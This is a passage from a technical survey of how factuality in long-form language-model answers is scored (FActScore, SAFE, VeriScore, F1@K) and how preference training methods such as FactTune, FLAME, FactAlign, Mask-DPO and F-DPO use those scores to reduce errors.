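| Claims | Everything in the answer | Everything, minus what a relevance check removes | Verifiable claims only |
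| Self-contained wording | No separate step | A model rewrites each claim | The extractor sees the neighbouring sentences |
| Evidence | The subject's Wikipedia article | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results |
| Final score | Factual precision | F1@K | F1@K |

### Extracting the claims

FActScore's extractor works on one sentence at a time and does not replace pronouns, so it can produce claims like "His notable film credits include The Game". This does little harm when the judge checks the claim only against the article about that actor. A search engine query needs the name, so SAFE calls a model again for every claim to replace vague references, and once more to decide whether the claim is worth checking. Song and colleagues report that processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. VeriScore's extractor receives the question, up to three sentences before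 the current one and one sentence after it, and writes the full name when it first extracts the claim.

The scorers also differ in which claims they check. SAFE treated "I am 1000% better" as a claim. From one sentence about Longwood House, it extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the sentence is true, the answer gets credit four times for much the same information. VeriScore keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the times, places or other details needed to identify it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster scorer based on VeriScore, adds that it should be possible to confirm or refute the claim using reliable outside sources.

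Three annotators compared SAFE's and VeriScore's claim lists for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the annotators had to pick the list with less unverifiable content and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

Some statements can't be split into separate claims without losing part of their meaning. One answer, for example, says that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A judge can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation. Claim extraction can also give different results on the same text. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*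 and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

FActScore's definition rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) still lists: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy these assumptions fairly well. The automatic version splits the subject's Wikipedia article into passages of up to 256 tokens, retrieves the five most relevant to a claim, and asks the judge "True or False?"

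VeriScore uses the claim itself as a search query and gives the judge the title, snippet and link of each result. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. All other claims count as unsupported, whether the results contradict them or are inconclusive. People checked 320 claims against these search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues then read the full web pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims, which confirmed one. Two others were too vague to check, and further searching on the remaining 12 found only one weak contradiction.

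An unsupported claim is usually one for which the search found nothing decisive, so the score depends on where the judge searches. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search inside SAFE to save money. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims still correlated with those from the original SAFE, at 0.93 and 0.82 respectively. A high correlation means that the two versions tend to rank answers alike, but one can still give higher or lower scores overall. VeriScore's precision on biographies fell by about twenty points when Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia.

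### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let $T$ be the number of claims extracted from an answer and $S$ the number that the judge finds supported. Factual precision is

$$P=\frac{S}{T}$$

This is all that FActScore measures, averaged over the prompts a model answers. A model can raise its precision by stating only what is safe, or by declining difficult prompts, which drop out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. Nobody can list every fact that an answer might have included, so they set a budget of $K$ supported claims and define recall as

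$$R_K=\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores zero under F1@20, which counts 20 supported claims as full recall. An answer with 25 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 15/25 = 0.60 and a recall of 15/20 = 0.75, so its F1@20 is 0.67. A longer answer with 60 claims, 30 of them supported, has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1@20 is also 0.67. These two answers get the same score, though the shorter one contains 10 unsupported claims and the longer one 30.

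Substituting the definitions shows how this trade-off works. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Adding a claim raises $T$ by one, and also raises $S$ by one if the judge accepts it. On average, the extra claim improves the score if its chance of acceptance exceeds $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current F1. For the answer with 25 claims, that threshold is one in three. Adding a guess with a 40% chance of acceptance would lower that answer's expected precision but raise its expected F1@20.

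The choice of $K$ also affects the score. SAFE bases it on the answer lengths people prefer. Bang and colleagues cite scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. VeriScore uses the median number of claims that a group of models produces in a subject area, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Adding a model that makes many claims can therefore change the other models' scores, and Amatya and colleagues found shifts of more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. If that reduced $K$ in our example from 20 to 15, the same answer would score 0.75.

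Two similar models can score differently just because one writes longer answers. Song and colleagues scored two versions of GPT-3.5, one averaging about 16 sentences per answer and the other about 9. The version with longer answers scored 56.0 and the other 43.5, a difference they attribute to recall.

### Scoring without evidence

When no reference text exists, a scorer can use the resampling method of Tian and colleagues. For a long text, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims as before and turns each into a question. A small model, usually the starting point for training, answers each question 20 times, and the program groups equivalent answers. The claim's truth score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the text's score is the average over its claims.

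Each question has to be precise. For the claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello", a good question is "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question is only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and the score would drop to 0.5 even though the model would consistently answer "cello" if asked about the instrument.

Suppose the answers to the good question are "cello" 17 times, "violin" twice and "flute" once. Tian and colleagues define the score as the share of answers in the largest group, here 17/20 or 0.85, whether or not the original claim belongs to that group. If the text had called him a flutist, that claim would also get 0.85. The method measures how consistently the model answers a question, and it works as a truth score only because models tend to be right when their answers are consistent.

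Consistent answers aren't always correct. Min and colleagues give the example of Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect. When asked whether he is Nigerian, their judge answered yes, apparently because of his name. If the resampled model also answers "Nigerian" all 20 times, the false claim gets a perfect score of 1.0, higher than the true claim about the cello. Drawing more samples would not correct the error. A related method, in which a judge compares each claim with several resampled texts and takes a majority vote, also accepted the claim.

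Evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, since the same judge also accepted the false claim after retrieval. The researchers caught the error with an additional test, in which another model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given a large body of text. The test drew on a passage calling Oboh a Canadian architect.

### How well the scorers agree with people

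To test FActScore, Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers to label biographies that three systems had written about 183 people. Where two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. InstructGPT had a factual precision of 42.5% by the human labels, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. The automatic scorer came within 2 percentage points of each figure.

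That figure makes the scorer look more accurate than it is. It takes the best variant for each system, and no single variant stayed under 2 points for all three. It also compares averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Labelling claims by coin toss gives every system a score of 50%, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. Errors that cancel out do little harm when ranking systems over hundreds of biographies, but a training signal compares individual answers to one prompt, so the scorer has to judge particular claims correctly.

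Tian and colleagues also had people check FActScore, using answers from a Llama model before any factuality training. FActScore overestimated the share of correct facts in biographies (66.9%, compared with 58.2% when people checked) and underestimated it in answers to medical questions (53.4%, compared with 66.2%).

The evidence for SAFE is narrower. Song and colleagues point out that its developers applied it to questions on 38 topics but validated it only on FActScore's biographies. For VeriScore's task, three people labelled the same 50 claims and all agreed on 82% of them, so the verdicts are reasonably well defined. Of the four general models tested, GPT-4o matched the human labels best. In the most recent check, from October 2026, Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore agreed with two human annotators on 84% of claims and was much more reliable when it accepted a claim than when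 it rejected one.

### A larger judge or better evidence?

Min and colleagues also tested several judges with and without retrieved passages, which helps to separate the effect of a judge's training from the effect of the passages. The table gives each judge's F1 score for spotting unsupported claims, which combines the share of its rejections that are correct with the share of unsupported claims it catches. Each column covers the biographies written by one of three systems.

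| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Llama 7B, from memory | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Llama 7B, with passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The 7B judge, which had extra training in following instructions, did better with passages than ChatGPT did from memory on all three systems. From memory, ChatGPT accepted far too many claims, and put the precision of its own biographies at 90.1%, against 58.3% by the human labels. When both judges had passages, ChatGPT did better by 9 to 18 points. So evidence made the larger difference in this experiment, and the stronger model was better because it used the evidence better. Size by itself mattered little, since a 65B Llama without the extra training did worse than the 7B judge even with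 passages.

The researchers looked at 30 errors that ChatGPT made when it had retrieved passages to consult. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence either way, often because ChatGPT would have needed the entire article to see that, for example, an actor never appeared in a film. In another 17%, other passages distracted it from the right one. Only 3% were plain misreadings of the right passage. Better search could therefore have fixed many of these errors, and a stronger model only a few.

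These models date from 2023, and later ones have memorised more facts, so the penalty for judging claims about famous people from memory has probably shrunk. It is less likely to have disappeared for obscure people. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Math and Code* that the judge and the trained model may have learned from similar text and so have the same gaps, which would make the judge miss the errors those gaps cause in the trained model.

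If checking a claim is mostly reading, a small model trained only to read might be enough. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker with 770 million parameters that decides whether a document supports a sentence. Real errors with human labels are scarce, so GPT-4 helped to create the training data. For example, given the claim that a bridge opened in 1932, GPT-4 might write two sentences that prove it only in combination, such as "The bridge opened a year after the mayor's election" and "The mayor won the election of 1931". It then writes a document containing both, which supports the claim, and another with one of them missing, which doesn't. A checker that only matches names and topics can't tell these documents apart.

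The researchers combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 from an existing dataset. On a benchmark of ten sets of human-labelled claims, the small checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. It did so without splitting sentences into atomic claims, which suggests that such splitting matters less when a checker has learned to examine every part of a sentence. The saving is considerable because checking a FActScore biography with 26 to 41 claims against five passages per claim takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Similarly, Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GPT-4o's verdicts, and it reached an F1 of 0.84 against human labels.

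Both small checkers, however, learned from a larger model and are given the evidence rather than having to find it. *MiniCheck* also assumes that a single document is enough to establish any supported claim. It shows that a specialised model could match the GPT-4 of early 2024 at comparing text with text, but not how it would compare with current models. Some researchers still prefer a large general model for evaluation. *Only Say What You Know*, for example, runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

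### Hard cases of "supported"

Even a judge that reads perfectly can determine only whether its evidence supports a claim. Hibo Wardere published a memoir about female genital mutilation, but FActScore counted this claim as an error because her Wikipedia article didn't mention the book. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three. That rate is modest, but it comes from biographies, which Wikipedia covers well. Fan and colleagues examined 700 sentences from answers to factual questions and counted how often each sentence's subject and object appeared together in a large body of text. Of the sentences whose subject and object never appeared together, 24% were correct. A scorer that counts missing evidence as error will penalise correct statements like these, which concern the subjects on which readers have the fewest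 other sources.

The reverse problem arises when many pages repeat a falsehood. Gerhard Fischer is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia article describes him as an inventor. According to Min and colleagues, he commercialised a device that already existed, and their annotators disagreed over how to label the claim that he invented it. VeriScore rejects a claim if search results contradict one another about it, but accepts a falsehood if all ten results repeat it. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, sentences whose subject and object appeared together at least 20 times were correct 81% of the time. A judge that relies on common knowledge is therefore usually right, but it cannot recognise the exceptions.

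Other claims are true only for a time. The Wikipedia copy used for FActScore dates from 1 April 2023. A judge that consults it today would accept the claim that Joe Biden is president of the United States and reject the same claim about Donald Trump. Live search avoids most such errors, but old pages stay online, and the same answer can score differently from one month to the next. Bang and colleagues chose a fixed reference text for their benchmark, in keeping with their definition of hallucination. Including dates in the claims would also help. "Joe Biden was president in April 2023" remains true whenever the judge reads it, and VeriScore's extractor is instructed to keep such details if the answer provides them.

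Finally, a claim can be true, current and well documented but not address the prompt. Amatya and colleagues call supported claims of this kind filler claims. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. Human annotators for FActScore could mark such claims as irrelevant, and judging by the published totals, these counted against the answer. The automatic version checks only whether a claim is true. VeriScore has no relevance test either, so filler claims increase both $S$ and $T$ and can raise both precision and recall.

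SAFE's relevance check is meant to catch this, for instance when an answer about the Eiffel Tower adds that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues tried SAFE's procedure on five texts with 211 claims. It removed 11% of the claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One question asked for examples of beautiful castles, and the check discarded the construction dates of a castle given as an example. A judge can't look up relevance in a reference source, because it depends on what the reader wanted to know.

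## Training on pairs of answers ranked by factuality

Scoring several answers to the same prompt claim by claim ranks them by factuality, and DPO needs only a ranking. In November 2023, Tian and colleagues combined this scoring with DPO in a method they called FactTune. Later researchers either built on FactTune or compared their own methods with it.

They chose preference training because predicting the next token does not reward caution. A model that always writes "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born is nearly always right, but its training loss is high because the training text often words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities has a lower loss, but it will sometimes name the wrong city.

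### From scores to pairs

The researchers started with the names of 355 well-known people and set 59 aside for testing. For each of the other 296, Llama 1 7B, an open model from early 2023, wrote ten short biographies. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities, so the ten texts differed. They then used FActScore to measure the factual precision of each biography. In each pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the higher precision as the preferred answer, and they dropped ties.

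If four biographies of the same person score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, they form six pairs, and five remain after the tie is dropped. Each biography that scored 0.8 is the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs. The judge has to score only 2,960 texts, which would take a person about 444 hours at nine minutes each. A second dataset covered medicine, with six questions about each of 150 conditions and six answers to each question, which yields up to 13,500 pairs.

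The model first learned to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, which taught it the format. It was then trained with DPO on the ranked pairs.

### Where the 58% comes from

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, the next version of the same model. The counts are averages per answer from FActScore. In medical answers, a fact counted as correct only if it was also relevant to the question.

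| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation stage only | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.03 / 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 / 5.50 | 63.6% |
| FactTune, scored against Wikipedia | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, scored without evidence | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

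The paper's best-known claim is that FactTune cuts the error rate for biographies by 58% relative to Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences for general conversation. On average, Llama 2 Chat gets 6.41 of 25.44 facts wrong (25.2%), while FactTune gets 2.00 of 19.06 wrong (10.5%). The same calculation gives a 40% reduction for medical answers.

Llama 2 Chat had not been trained to write short biographies in this format, so the model from the imitation stage is a better baseline for measuring the effect of DPO. Compared with that model, DPO cut the error rate by 65% and added almost five correct facts per biography. Applying FactTune to Llama 2 Chat itself produced a smaller gain, raising the share of correct facts from 74.8% to 83.1% and cutting the error rate by a third.

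None of the people in the test appeared in the training pairs, so the model cannot have learned their birthplaces or careers from those pairs. Training must have changed how the model used information it had already learned, perhaps by making it favour its more reliable claims in general.

### How much the judge contributed

GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a fine-tuned 7B model checked them against a Wikipedia article, so the judge's advantage came largely from having the article. The researchers chose only people and medical conditions with a Wikipedia page, and this kind of judge works best on such topics.

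The version without evidence, which used the resampling score, achieved about three-quarters of the Wikipedia version's gain in precision on Llama 2 biographies, and less than half on medical questions. It also left the model with slightly fewer correct facts per biography than the imitation stage, while the version with Wikipedia added many. A model's own consistency can apparently identify claims to drop, but the article was more useful for identifying details the model could safely add.

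In the resampling experiments, the researchers used either a crude comparison of words or a judgement by GPT-3.5 to decide whether two sampled answers matched. Surprisingly, the word comparison produced better biographies, with 84.0% of facts correct against 79.4%. They suspect that word matching errs in the same direction on every example, whereas GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. This matters for every method that turns scores into pairs, because a constant error leaves the order of two answers unchanged while an irregular one can reverse it.

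Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to create the training pairs and to measure the outcome, so the model might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more factual. To check, they hired people to count the facts and errors in answers from Llama 1, and gave them the title of the Wikipedia article to consult.

| Share of facts correct | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% |
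| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |
| Medical answers, people | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |

For biographies, the gain was as large in human evaluation as it was in FActScore. For medical answers, it was 17.6 points in human evaluation and 27.2 in FActScore. Both measures show an improvement, but part of the medical gain may be specific to FActScore.

Training also changed the writing style, although the reward did not measure style. Sentences became simpler and more direct, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama 1 as less conversational than its starting version on 77.5% of 40 questions, and the trained Llama 2 on 65.6% of 32. Perhaps plainer sentences give the extractor fewer incidental claims that cannot be confirmed from Wikipedia.

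### Whose answers to learn from

FactTune ranks a model's own biographies, some of which are poor. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 2 7B on much better biographies produced with a search engine, and found that this made the model less factual.

Before fine-tuning, their model had a FActScore of 39.1 on biographies, or 55.4 with retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt. They then fine-tuned it to write biographies without the passages. Training it to imitate its own unaided biographies lowered the score to 37.9, and training it to imitate the more factual, retrieval-aided ones lowered it to 35.7. The differences were much larger with preference training. When the retrieval-aided biographies were the preferred answers and the unaided ones the rejected answers, the score fell to 23.5, with about 35 unsupported facts per biography. When both answers in each pair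 were unaided and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, the score rose to 41.6.

The preferred texts in the failed experiment were more accurate, but they contained details the model had never learned. The model had no source to look them up in, but it could learn to write in as much detail, and it guessed what it didn't know.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. On the test questions, 49.2% of the starting model's sentences were correct. Training on pairs of its own answers raised that share to 77.5%, while training on pairs written by a different model of similar size raised it to 59.4%. Training on pairs whose preferred answers came from Llama 3.1 with a reference document in its prompt lowered that share to 39.4%.

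A judge can use evidence that the trained model lacks, as long as the evidence affects only the ranking. If the preferred answers include that evidence, they can become harmful training examples.

### Factuality alongside helpfulness

Biographies are an easy case because accuracy is nearly all that matters in them, but an assistant also has to tell stories and give advice. Lin and colleagues argue that both stages of an assistant's usual training make it less factual, and they measured this on Llama 2 70B.

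In the first stage, the model imitates answers that people wrote. People know things the model does not, so their answers have the same drawback as the retrieval-aided biographies. The pretrained model scored 53.1 on FActScore with five example biographies in its prompt. After fine-tuning on 3,200 human answers, it scored 44.7.

The second stage uses DPO with a reward for following instructions. In this experiment, the fine-tuned model judged its own answers on a five-point scale that covered relevance, coverage, clarity and expertise. A long answer full of specifics scores well on this scale whether or not the specifics are true. After this stage, the model's biographies were 22% longer on average and contained 3.5 more correct facts, but also 8.2 more errors. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard rewards favour long and detailed answers, and that many of the false claims come from the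 extra detail.

Their remedy, FLAME, first has the model classify each prompt by whether the answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs such knowledge, unlike a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The sorting is rough, since the model also classified a request to solve a cubic equation as factual. In total, it classified 1,013 of the 3,200 prompts as factual.

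For the factual prompts, FLAME replaces the human answers with the pretrained model's own. For each prompt, it gives the model five similar prompts with their human answers as examples of the expected form, and the model generates ten answers from what it learned in pretraining. For all other prompts, FLAME still trains on the human answers.

In the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model writes four answers to each prompt. The instruction-following reward works as before, and the answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. For factual prompts, a separate reward measures factual precision, and its highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a second pair. The researchers discard this second pair if its answers differ by more than half a point in instruction following, because it could otherwise teach the model to prefer an unhelpful answer for making fewer claims. The model then trains on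 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs. Adding the two rewards into one score before choosing pairs gave no clear benefit.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Win rate on AlpacaEval | FActScore, biographies | Correct / unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, five examples in the prompt | – | 53.1 | 15.3 / 13.5 |
| Imitation of human answers | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
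| The same, then DPO for instructions (standard) | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| The same, then DPO for factuality only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| FLAME, imitation stage | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |

The win rates compare each model with the standard one, which has 50% by definition. Training for factuality alone, much as FactTune does, made biographies more precise, but the resulting model lost about 59% of comparisons with the standard one. FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than standard training on biographies without doing worse at following instructions. It also scored 7.1 points higher on factual prompts from AlpacaEval and 6.0 points higher on a third set of questions. Amatya and colleagues replicated the gain on biographies but not the claim that FLAME achieves it without reducing helpfulness.

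FLAME made fewer errors for a given amount of detail than standard alignment, but standard alignment itself makes a model less factual. More than half of the facts in FLAME's biographies still lacked support, and its own DPO stage lowered precision from 49.5 to 47.9 and added nine errors per text. The pretrained model, prompted with five examples, remained the most precise of all, though it wrote much less.

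Its judge was also far weaker than the trained model, apart from having access to evidence. A 7-billion-parameter Llama checked the claims of a 70-billion-parameter model using ten retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues compared the judge's error counts with human annotations and found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.34. If there are no ties, this means the judge and the annotators ranked 67% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. The fine-tuned 70B model did no better as a judge (0.31). Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the small judge's correlation to 0.25.

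A noisy ranking can still make a model more factual, at least when each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers. Using every pair with a large enough difference in score, which is closer to FactTune's approach, gave more data but practically the same result. The researchers also tried to make the reward more accurate by having the model remove sentences that make no claim, such as "Of course.", before scoring. The model misclassified too many sentences, and the biographies got worse.

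### Labels for single sentences

Both methods give each answer a single label that doesn't preserve the scorer's verdicts on individual claims, so DPO also reinforces any errors in the preferred biography.

*FactAlign* uses them by giving up pairs. Its algorithm extends Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let $r_\theta$ be the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and let $z_0$ be the average divergence between the two models. Without its optional weights, the loss for one answer is

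$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}1-\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt] 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

Training should make good answers more likely, and bad answers less likely, than general drift would. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. This threshold split the answers into two roughly equal groups, and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 gave worse results.

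The same loss then applies to every sentence, with the prompt and all earlier sentences as its context. A sentence counts as good only if the judge supports all of its claims. In the text "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris. He is a flutist.", training raises the probability of the first sentence and lowers that of the second, whatever label the whole answer has. The total loss adds the two levels and counts the sentence level double:

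$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sentence}}$$

With a single round of training, removing the sentence-level loss lowered F1@100 from 77.1 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. GPT-3.5 judged the claims, using up to two Wikipedia searches for each.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 77.4% | 66.8 |
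| The same with FactAlign | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 71.9% | 121.5 |
| The same with FactAlign | 87.3 | 78.5% | 132.6 |
| GPT-3.5, for comparison | 61.6 | 89.3% | 52.4 |

Gemma's gain of 25 points comes almost entirely from longer answers. An answer with 135 claims at the old precision would score about 87. Unsupported claims rose from roughly 15 per answer to 28. On this score, the 2-billion-parameter model overtook its own judge, which was more precise but wrote less than half as much. The test prompts asked for as many details as possible, so longer answers were partly what the user wanted. Llama 3 already wrote long answers, and it improved mostly in precision, with about five fewer unsupported claims per answer.

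Part of the improvement came from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset that GPT-4 had scored, which the training mixture also included. Without it, Gemma overfitted, often repeated itself and scored 61.3, slightly below its starting point. In a replication, Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the released model had improved, but they found no improvement in their own retraining, which left out the general data.

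Gu and colleagues keep the pairs and mask parts of them. An annotator model called ANAH-v2, which its developers had trained to detect hallucinations, marks each sentence as correct or incorrect. The answer with the larger share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one. DPO's log-ratio for an answer is a sum over its sentences, so leaving some out is simple:

$$M_w=\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i)},\qquad M_l=\sum_{j\ \text{incorrect}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j)}$$

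Here $s_i$ is a sentence in the preferred answer, $s_j$ is a sentence in the rejected answer, and each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding sentences. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M_w-\beta M_l)$. It no longer raises the probability of a wrong birth year in the preferred biography or lowers the probability of a true sentence in the rejected one.

Measured by ANAH-v2, masking raised the share of correct sentences from 68.4% with ordinary DPO to 77.5%. But ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. FActScore, which was not used in training, scored the starting model at 19.4%, ordinary DPO at 23.4% and the masked version at 25.6% on the same questions. The order is the same, but the gain from masking is only 2.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 under ANAH-v2.

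On biographies, which the training data did not cover, the masked version rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, just ahead of FactTune's 38.0% on the same base model. It improved by writing less, which cut incorrect facts from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography but also cut correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune produced 15.9 correct facts and 24.0 incorrect ones. A reader who wants few errors would choose the masked model, though one who can check the claims might prefer FactTune for its additional correct facts.

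### Correcting existing preference data

Developers already have large collections of preference pairs, but in some pairs the preferred answer is the false one. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a confident sentence naming Sydney may rank above the one-word answer "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, January 2026) describes F-DPO, a way to correct such pairs.

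GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer has a 1 and the rejected one a 0, the two swap places. After the swap, let $\Delta h$ be 1 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and let $m$ be the difference of log-ratios that DPO normally uses. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

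When both answers have the same label, this is ordinary DPO. When they differ, the model has to favour the factual answer by a margin of $\lambda$ before the pair stops having much effect on training. The researchers recommend $\lambda=100$, a very large margin. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, an ordinary pair starts with a weight of 0.5 that soon shrinks, while a pair with a margin starts near 1 and stays there until $m$ approaches 100. In practice, factual differences keep influencing training long after differences of style would have stopped having much effect.

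The 45,000 training pairs came from Skywork, a public preference collection, and from a model that rewrote correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. These rewrites are useful because the two answers can be alike in tone and length and differ mainly in their facts. In 20,000 of the 45,000 pairs, only the rejected answer was hallucinated.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For three of them, the table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

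| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse by this measure, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' criticism of standard rewards. F-DPO improved six of the seven, while Gemma 2 2B got slightly worse. For Qwen2.5 14B, swapping labels alone lowered the rate to 3.6%, using the margin alone lowered it to 3.2%, and combining them lowered it to 0.8%.

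This judge depends on its own knowledge more than any other described so far. It labels answers without an article or a search, so its knowledge limits how accurate the labels can be. The same model also labelled the training data and scored the results. On a sample of outputs, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human annotations, which suggests that the scores are generally reliable but does not rule out errors that the judge and the trained model share.

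Its definition of factuality was also broad. The labelling prompt classes vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated. In one published example, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The ordinary DPO model goes along with the request and gets a factuality score of 1, because its answer "promotes illegal and unethical actions". The F-DPO model refuses and gets a 9. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from better refusals.

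F-DPO's results outside the original data are mixed. It changed little on AlpacaEval prompts, where the rates were already low. Qwen2.5 14B went from 0.9% to 0.8%, and Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the original data, went from 1.7% to 3.0%. TruthfulQA gives stronger support because its multiple-choice form has fixed answers and needs no judge. On questions with a single correct option, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

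### Answers that go out of date

All these methods learn offline, which saves compute because the judge evaluates each answer only once. But the answers stay fixed while the model changes during training. Suppose several sampled biographies call Yo-Yo Ma a flutist. DPO soon makes that word unlikely, and the pairs that contain it then have little further effect on the model. If the model has meanwhile begun to write longer biographies and name a conservatory he never attended, no pair in the dataset penalises the new mistake.

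*FactAlign* offers the most direct evidence that collecting new answers during training helps. Its full version runs three rounds, and before each one the current model answers a new set of prompts for the judge to score. Gemma's F1@100 was 86.5 with all three rounds and 77.1 with only one. Training for longer on the same answers made the result worse, and the researchers conclude that the data "quickly becomes stale". The later rounds also used new prompts, so the newer answers may not explain the whole gain. Precision barely changed, from 78.4% after one round to 79.6% after three. Most of the gain came from the model making more claims at about the same accuracy.

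A model can still learn from answers that differ from those it would write itself. In the FactTune experiments, Llama 2 trained on biographies written by Llama 1, and its precision rose by 19 points. The imitation stage probably helped by moving Llama 2 towards those answers before DPO began. Amatya and colleagues accept that fixed answers become less representative of the model's output as training goes on, but offline and on-policy methods performed similarly in their comparison.

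## Rewarding supported claims during reinforcement learning

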